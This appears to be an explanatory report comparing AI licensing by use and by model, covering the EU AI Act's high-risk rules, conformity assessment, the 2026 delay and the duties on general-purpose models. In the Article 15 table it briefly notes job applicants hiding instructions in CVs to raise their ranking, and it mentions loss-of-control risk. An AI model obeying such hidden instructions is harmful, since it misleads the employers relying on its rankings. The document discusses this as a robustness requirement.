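# Licensing AI by use or by model: the EU AI Act and the case for model licences

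## What a licence is and where in the making of AI it can apply

AI licensing would require a company to get permission from a public authority before it builds, releases or uses certain kinds of artificial intelligence. Some proposals would require a licence for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Others would require one for the most capable models, the trained networks on which many products run, regardless of how they are later used. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly classifies AI by use. It also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, but it does not require a licence to build one.

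For a long time, it hardly mattered whether an authority checked the product or the model. A program for reading X-rays contained a model that read X-rays, so checking the program more or less checked the model. This changed with foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers offer them through chatbots, programming interfaces and free downloads that are not tied to any sector, so other companies can build them into many kinds of products, some of them safety-critical. One model may now have thousands of uses. An authority that examines products one by one will examine the same model repeatedly, while an authority that examines the model cannot know every product that will be built on it. A single product may also combine several models with other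 software, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out.

### The parts of a licence

A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before starting an activity, and that the authority can refuse, limit or take back. For example, the law forbids driving on public roads without a driving licence. To get one, an applicant has to pass a theory test and a practical test. A public agency decides whether to grant the licence, and it can attach conditions, such as requiring the driver to wear glasses, or revoke the licence later. In Britain, according to the government's guide *Penalty points (endorsements)*, a driver who collects six or more points within two years of passing the test loses the licence and has to take both tests again.

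The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale, in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), define licensing as a system in which an activity is unlawful until whoever wants to carry it out has proved that it meets the requirements. Missing evidence therefore counts against the applicant, so a product stays off the market if nobody can tell whether it is safe.

Lawyers call rules of this sort ex ante because they apply before an activity starts or a product reaches anyone. Ex post rules apply after a harm or a breach, through fines, bans or damages. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier AI models, describes how American drug law moved from ex post towards ex ante rules after a disaster. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity.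 It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors retrieved the last of it. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

It is safer to identify a licence by the parts of this definition than by its name, because statutes use the word more loosely. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, counts permits, certificates, approvals and even registrations as licenses. A registration scheme can also involve more than its name suggests: the US Federal Select Agent Program nominally registers people who hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, but according to Anderljung and colleagues it also imposes handling rules, security risk assessments and inspections.

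### Controls that stop short of a licence

Governments have several other ways to control a risky activity, and AI laws borrow from all of them.

Under **self-certification**, the company itself decides whether its product meets the standards. Car makers in the United States work this way. The federal regulator does not approve vehicle types or certify vehicles, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). The manufacturer must take reasonable care in declaring that its car meets the federal standards, and may face civil penalties if it breaks the rules. The standards are as binding as they would be under a licence, but no outside body has to approve the car before it is sold.

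**Registration** puts a business on a list, which mainly helps the authority know whom to inspect. Anyone opening a café in England has to register it with the local council at least 28 days before trading. Registration is free and the council can't refuse it, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Register a food business*.

**Notification** means reporting a particular event or product. The organiser of a public march in Britain must give the police the date, route and organisers' names in writing six days ahead, according to the government's page *Protests and marches*. The organiser needs no permission, though the police may change the route or set other conditions. Cosmetics in Europe are a purer case, because companies enter their products in an EU portal before sale with no approval and no checking of the data, according to the German government's Bundesportal.

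**A power to block** comes closest to a licence. A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan takes effect 30 days after it arrives unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* list the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable risk to the patients, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can also halt a trial that is already running. A trial can therefore start without a reply from the FDA, whereas an applicant for a licence has to wait for approval. In practice, this difference probably matters much only if the authority lacks the staff to read every application in time.

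**Liability** applies only after someone has been hurt. A customer who slips on a shop's wet floor can sue for damages. The prospect of paying may make the shop more careful, but the shop needs no contact with an authority beforehand.

Several of these controls can apply to one product. For example, a regulator can put a new drug's trials on hold before they start and must approve the drug before it is sold, and its maker may still be sued afterwards.

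### From a planned training run to daily use

An invented example shows where a licence could apply. A developer trains a large general-purpose model. A software firm builds it into a product that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses the product to hire staff.

**Before training**, the developer has a plan, a budget and a supply of chips. It can estimate the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the run will take, so a law can set a threshold for it. The model doesn't exist yet, so an authority can examine only the plan and the company. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer whose planned run exceeds a large threshold would apply for a "training authorization". The application would cover details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and the agreed safety and security measures, which the regulator would verify. Requiring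 permission this early is unusual but has precedents. American companies, for example, need a special certificate to test experimental aircraft.

**During training**, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals and can test them. An authority could make further training depend on the results. *Certified Safe* also proposes that, during this period, the regulator write down the requirements the finished model must meet before release and the developer plan an experiment for each one.

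**Internal use** begins once the model works, often before anyone outside hears of it. The developer's staff use it, and paid testers try it out. Anderljung and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between development and deployment. They also note that a developer may never intend to release a model widely, and may instead use it to create intellectual property to sell. A licence that applies only at release would miss such a model, and would come too late for a model stolen before release. The developer would again be the one to seek permission for internal use, and the requirement would be hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* counts unsanctioned deployment inside the company among the main obstacles to its own scheme.

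**Release** is where a model licence would look most like drug approval. The developer would submit test results and wait for a decision. Under the *Certified Safe* scheme, a successful applicant would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions of legal deployment and the safety measures it must maintain afterwards. What revoking the licence could achieve depends on how the model was released. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it has published the trained parameters (an "open-weight" model), everyone who downloaded them still has a copy.

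**Integration** involves a new applicant, the software firm, which turns the model into an AI system by adding an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps a database of past hires. The European Commission makes the same distinction in its published answers on the AI Act, saying that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. If the system's use counts as high-risk under the Act, as hiring generally does, the firm must make sure the system meets set requirements before selling it.

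The line between an AI model and an AI system is not settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and finds 83 definitions of an AI system or related terms and 43 of a model. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. The distinction matters in legal disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the handling of personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the paper notes that the data may already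 have been embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service would not affect it. A licensing law would have to define the boundary between model and system in advance, because the boundary determines who must apply for a licence and what the licence covers.

**Use** is the supermarket chain's part. The AI Act calls a professional user a deployer. A law could require the chain to get its own licence, much as a driver needs one even for a car that meets every standard. The authority would look at how the chain uses the rankings and whether a person checks them.

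AI agents, systems that carry out actions as well as produce text, make this last stage harder to regulate. The European Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions of system and model are sufficient to cover agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares rules in the EU, the United States, China and India, concludes that all four regimes regulate the data and the model, but none regulates the agent at the point where it acts. Both could be right, because a law can cover an agent as a product before sale and still do little to control what it does in use.

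### Four questions for any regime

Ball and Ramakrishnan separate what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. Rules can also differ in when they apply, as the stages above show, and in who decides, as with the alternatives to licensing.

| Question | Possible answers | Dispute it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | An intended use; a property of the model, such as training compute; a feature of the company, such as research spending | Use or model |
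| What comes under examination? | The system in its use; the model; the company's procedures | Use or model |
| At which stage? | Before training, internal use, release, sale of a system, or use by a deployer | Development or release |
| Who decides? | The company; an independent body; a public authority; a court, after harm | Licence or another control |

People who argue about "use or model" are often arguing about both the trigger and the examination, but a law can base the two on different things. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the model as its trigger but required a safety plan from the company. Its final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest another trigger for some of their requirements, the number of people affected. A provider might have to demonstrate basic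 fairness, accuracy and validity once more than a million people use or are affected by its system. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company, for example on its yearly spending on AI research.

"Development or release" is a dispute about the stage at which a licence should apply, and it is separate from the dispute about whether to license by use or by model. Someone may want an authority to examine the most capable models and still think it should not intervene in training before there is a model to test.

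The last question decides whether a regime is a licence at all. An authority can decide without doing the testing itself. Aircraft makers, for example, run tests they designed with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which verifies that the design complies before approving it. But a company that checks its own product against the same requirements and then sells it has certified itself, however strict the requirements are. Malgieri and Pasquale similarly contrast the draft AI Act's conformity assessment, which must be done before sale, with the public authorisation they would prefer.

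A public authority that grants licences must also decide what to license. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. A bank holds a licence to operate, which its supervisor can revoke, while a drug company needs separate approval for each new drug. A developer with a bank-style licence could start training its next model without a new application, but under drug-style approval it would have to apply for each model.

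## How the EU AI Act controls high-risk uses

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses, requires disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content, and leaves most other systems alone. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them. This requirement resembles a licence, but developers assess most of these systems themselves.

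### The four classes

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

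Article 6 sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first depends on Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. A typical example is software that helps to steer a surgical robot. In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

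An AI system can also count as high-risk under Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. In employment, for example, the list includes tools for choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss, but not a program that books meeting rooms for the personnel department. The Commission can add uses to the list without a full new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects.

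Article 50 adds transparency duties, most of which have applied since August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, companies that offer image or text generators must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

The Act places almost no requirements on anything else, such as spam filters or video games. Companies must still help their staff learn about AI, though the 2026 amendments softened this duty.

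Nobody knows exactly how many systems are high-risk. The Commission says in its overview that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, but gives no figure. In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, it assumed that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, classified 18% of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the other 40% unclear. Both estimates predate the Act's final text, and neither comes from a representative sample of the market. The 40% figure is probably more useful than the 18%, because the Act relies on companies to classify their own systems.

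### How the intended purpose decides the class

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and sales material, and technical documentation. The provider decides whether that purpose is high-risk. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that police products on sale, can check the decision.

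The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, show how much a system's classification depends on its purpose. A system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and financial statements, is not, even if the two work in much the same way.

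According to the European Commission, having a person review the results does not change a system's class, because its purpose stays the same. If a tool is split into several harmless-looking modules that together influence a decision about someone, the Commission's draft guidelines still treat them as one system. The guidelines extend this rule to AI agents that work together.

General-purpose systems such as chatbots fit this scheme less easily. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

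Unlike the Act's other bans, the newest one depends on what a system can do as well as what it is for. The amended Article 5 prohibits selling a system whose purpose is to make non-consensual sexual images. It also prohibits selling an image generator that was never meant for this, if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without much technical effort and lacks adequate safeguards.

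### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some tools fall within an Annex III use but hardly affect anyone. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format.
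- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advertisement.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school might use such a tool to check whether a teacher's marks have been inconsistent.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents.

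The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if their use appears in Annex III. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. Many of the tools that people worry about most therefore do not qualify for the exemption.

The provider applies the exemption itself, without seeking approval. It has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system, give it to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the database form but kept the duty to register, so the authorities at least have a list of the companies that have exempted themselves.

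### A tool that ranks job applicants

Under the Act's high-risk rules, the software firm in the previous section's hiring example is the provider of the ranking tool, and the supermarket chain is its deployer. The company that made the underlying model has its own duties under a separate chapter.

A hiring tool that ranks candidates is straightforward to classify as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the draft guidelines name tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. The exemption from high-risk status does not apply, because ranking people by their likely suitability for a job is profiling. If the tool also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, that feature would be illegal according to the Commission's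 guidelines on prohibited practices.

**The requirements** are in Articles 8 to 15. Under Article 8, a system must meet the requirements in the other seven articles, taking into account its purpose and the state of the art.

| Article | What it requires | What this could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Finding and reducing foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Testing whether the tool marks people down for career breaks |
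| 10: data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias | Making sure that the test applications include enough older candidates |
| 11: documentation | A technical file showing that the system complies | Describing the design, the tests and the known weaknesses |
| 12: records | Automatic logs | Storing enough about each ranking to trace a problem later |
| 13: instructions | Information that lets the deployer understand and use the output | Telling the supermarket for which groups the rankings are less accurate |
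| 14: human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Letting a recruiter see why someone ranked low and change the result |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each | Preventing applicants from raising their rank with hidden instructions in a CV |

None of these articles sets a threshold for compliance, such as how accurate a ranking must be under Article 15 or how much bias is too much under Article 10. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of this detail. Until they do, the firm has to decide what is good enough, and an authority may later disagree.

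The firm also depends on a model it did not build. It can test the rankings but can't inspect the data behind the model unless the developer lets it. Article 25(4) therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The amended Act allows fines for breaching this duty. The duty still applies to developers that publish general-purpose models under an open-source licence, but suppliers of other open-source components are exempt.

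**The conformity assessment** comes next. For this tool the firm must use the procedure in Annex VI, called internal control. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page gives its three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies with Articles 8 to 15.
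3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

The provider therefore assesses its own compliance, using a file it compiled itself. This can still be useful, because a firm that has to test for bias and keep the results may find problems it would otherwise have missed, and if it ignores them, the file will be evidence against it. But a careless firm can complete all three steps without any outsider noticing its carelessness.

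**Paperwork before sale** is the last step. The firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the tool complies, and keeps it for ten years. It puts the CE mark on the tool, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. It then registers itself and the tool in the EU database, and can start selling without an official approving the entry.

**The supermarket** has fewer duties, mostly in Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and make sure any data it feeds in suits the purpose. It has to keep the logs for at least six months and stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. An applicant turned down because of a ranking can ask the supermarket to explain what part the tool played. A public employer would have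 to do more, including a written assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

After the sale, the firm has to keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents, which can include breaches of discrimination law. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and the data, and in some cases the source code. It can also order the firm to fix or withdraw the tool, and the firm risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the firm changes the tool substantially, it has to assess the tool again. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one could well count as a substantial change, unless the firm planned for it in the original assessment. Since developers now release new models every few months, reassessment may become a regular task.

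The authority's powers are considerable, but they begin after the firm has put the tool on the market without outside permission. The same is true of every other use under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including exam marking, credit scoring and the evaluation of asylum applications. For these uses the Act relies on self-certification, as American car regulation does, so most of the high-risk regime is certification rather than licensing.

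Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. Providers could then no longer certify themselves, although the outside assessor would still usually be a private body.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The supermarket's lighter duties assume that it uses the tool as sold. Article 25 makes it the provider, with all the duties described above, if it does any of the following:

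- It puts its own name or trademark on the tool, for example to offer it to its franchisees as a company product. A contract can divide the duties differently in this case.
- It substantially modifies the tool, and the result is still high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose that instead of buying the ranking tool, the supermarket's recruiters set up an ordinary office chatbot to score every CV, although its provider has clearly excluded hiring. The supermarket has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it would have to produce the technical file, carry out the Annex VI assessment and register the system, which few personnel departments could do.

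The supermarket in the chatbot example also could not count on much help from the original provider. When a new provider takes over, the original one must normally share documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The amended Article 25 drops this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The supermarket would be responsible for a system that it did not make and might not be able to examine.

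The line between ordinary use and a change of purpose is less clear. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise one CV is doing something rather different from a company that uses it to score all its applicants. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these cases. Enforcement will be difficult in any case, because an authority cannot easily find out what a recruiter types into a chatbot.

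### Facial recognition and outside assessors

Biometric systems are the only group in Annex III that an outside body may have to check before sale. The group includes remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. It also includes emotion recognition, where this is legal, and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. It excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the software a phone uses to recognise its owner.

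Under Article 43(1), the provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission issues. If these don't exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must go to a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated for this work.

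At present, providers of biometric systems could not use the self-assessment route because the necessary standards are missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI has appeared. It covers quality management, not the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Unless more standards or common specifications are available before the rules start to apply, every such provider covered by the rules will need assessment by a notified body.

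Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also look at the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's evidence does not convince it. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate that lasts for up to four years. It can refuse a certificate, or later restrict or withdraw it.

This is much closer to a licence than anything the job-ranking tool goes through, because the system can't go on sale until a notified body approves it. The main difference from a licence is that the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. A body that wants repeat business has some reason to be accommodating, although the state can cancel its designation if it does poor work.

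### The parts that come closest to a licence

For some biometric systems, the Act in effect requires a licence. If a system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities and must be assessed under Annex VII, the provider can't choose its assessor. A market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, and for police systems this will often be the national data protection authority. A public authority therefore decides before sale whether to approve the system, and can refuse, restrict or withdraw approval. The licence is for a particular use, since the same software may follow a different assessment procedure if the customer is a shopping centre.

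The 2026 amendments give the Commission a similar role, but only for a small group of systems. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is also responsible for assessing some of these systems before they reach the market. The provider applies to the Commission, and a notified body carries out the assessment on the Commission's behalf.

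The change applies only where Article 43 already requires an outside assessment, so it is a smaller step towards licensing the largest AI companies than it looks. Within Annex III that means biometrics, as the regulation's explanatory text in the Future of Life Institute's copy confirms. The rule for companies that build on their own models also excludes products under Annex I. If a leading AI developer built a facial recognition system on its own model, it might have to apply to the Commission. If it built a job-ranking tool on the same model, the AI Office would supervise the tool after sale, but the developer would still assess it alone. The change does not require anyone to get approval for a model.

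The Act also requires a few permissions that are separate from conformity assessment. The strictest concerns police use of live facial recognition in public places. Article 5 bans this except for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Even then, national law must allow it, and the police, as users of the system, must get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority before each use. In an emergency they can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete the results if they are refused.

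Under Article 60, a provider also needs approval to test an unfinished Annex III system in real conditions. It submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. This is closer to the American procedure for drug trials than to a full licence.

Products under Annex I follow the assessment procedures in their own product laws. Many medical devices need assessment by a notified body, while makers of some other products can assess themselves if they apply the right standards. The amended Act makes clear that adding high-risk AI to such a product does not by itself require the maker to use an outside assessor. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the annex, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Their makers need approval from a public authority before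 sale, so some of Europe's strictest permission requirements for AI come from vehicle and aviation laws.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Almost none of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards and other guidance were late, and the national authorities that should enforce the rules were set up late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and in May it was still consulting on a draft.

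A company could in theory comply without standards, since the requirements are in the Act. But it would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, at the risk of a large fine, and a biometric provider would need a notified body that might not exist yet. The delay therefore has a reasonable basis. However, it leaves people such as job applicants without the Act's protections for another 16 months, although discrimination and data protection law still apply to the tools that employers use.

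A system that is already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the regulation, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was lawfully sold before that date. If the software firm sells its ranking tool to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others without carrying out the assessment. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

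## How the EU AI Act treats general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates some models directly, whatever anyone later uses them for. Any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to document it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. No developer needs permission to train or release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, have them taken off the market and fine their developers.

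### How models entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose, but a model that can do many things has no particular purpose. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Parliament and the Council of member states added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

The Parliament's version came in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT launched. It would have required developers of all "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to test their models throughout development and register them in an EU database.

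In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for general-purpose models. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models can and can't do, and would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers, had lobbied against strict model rules.

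The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers. Providers of all general-purpose models must document them and disclose information about them, but only providers of the most capable models must also manage risk. These duties are binding, as the Parliament wanted, but most of the detail is in a code of practice written with the industry's help.

### What every provider must do

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which leaves borderline cases unclear. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which use training compute instead of parameter count, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

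The provider is whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market, from any country and whether or not it charges money. Article 53 gives every provider four duties:

- It must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and meet their own obligations.
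- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

In the hiring example, the second duty helps the software firm behind the ranking tool. The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence with its parameters published, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU also needs a representative there.

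A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the company's duties under Article 53 should then cover only the modification. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 does not require a model to be safe, so a developer that kept good records could release a dangerous model and still comply with the article.

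### The 10²⁵ threshold and what follows from it

The duties to manage risk apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act uses to mean the risk that the most advanced models cause large-scale harm, for example through easier development of chemical or biological weapons or loss of human control over the model. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission cites an estimate that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

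Compute is only a stand-in for capability, and people disagree about whether it picks out the right models. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate. The Commission can also change the threshold without a full new law.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. Developers plan their computing budgets well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a large model before its training is complete. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. Training can continue in the meantime.

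Article 55 then adds four duties. The developer must:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that arise from developing the model;
3. record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

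Like the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, Article 55 sets no threshold for compliance. It doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or which tests would determine this.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with about 1,000 participants. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and companies that sign it must do a good deal of work before releasing a model.

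The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that explains when the company will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and who is responsible. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the notification under Article 52, and at least two weeks before release. The company gives the AI Office a copy.

The company then has to identify the model's risks, and it must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It normally has to involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

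The company then decides whether to release the model by comparing the results with the risk tiers in its own framework, leaving a margin for error. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. It must send the AI Office a Model Report with its reasoning and evidence by the day of release, although in some circumstances it may send an interim version by then and the complete report up to 15 working days later.

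None of this requires the AI Office's approval, and the company assesses itself against a standard it sets. This resembles internal control for hiring tools, except that the AI Office receives the evidence without having to request it.

Part of the Code concerns the company more than the model. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

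About two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet its duties under the Act and show by other means that it complies. A signatory gets a recognised way of showing compliance, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards could do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

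### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Under Article 88, it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the company complies. The request has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

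If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

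Article 93 contains the strongest powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores a request can be fined, so in practice the request works as an order. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

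The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the Act sets no such condition for removing a model from the market, only the general one that a measure must be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and Article 94 gives the company procedural rights.

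Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for breaching their duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

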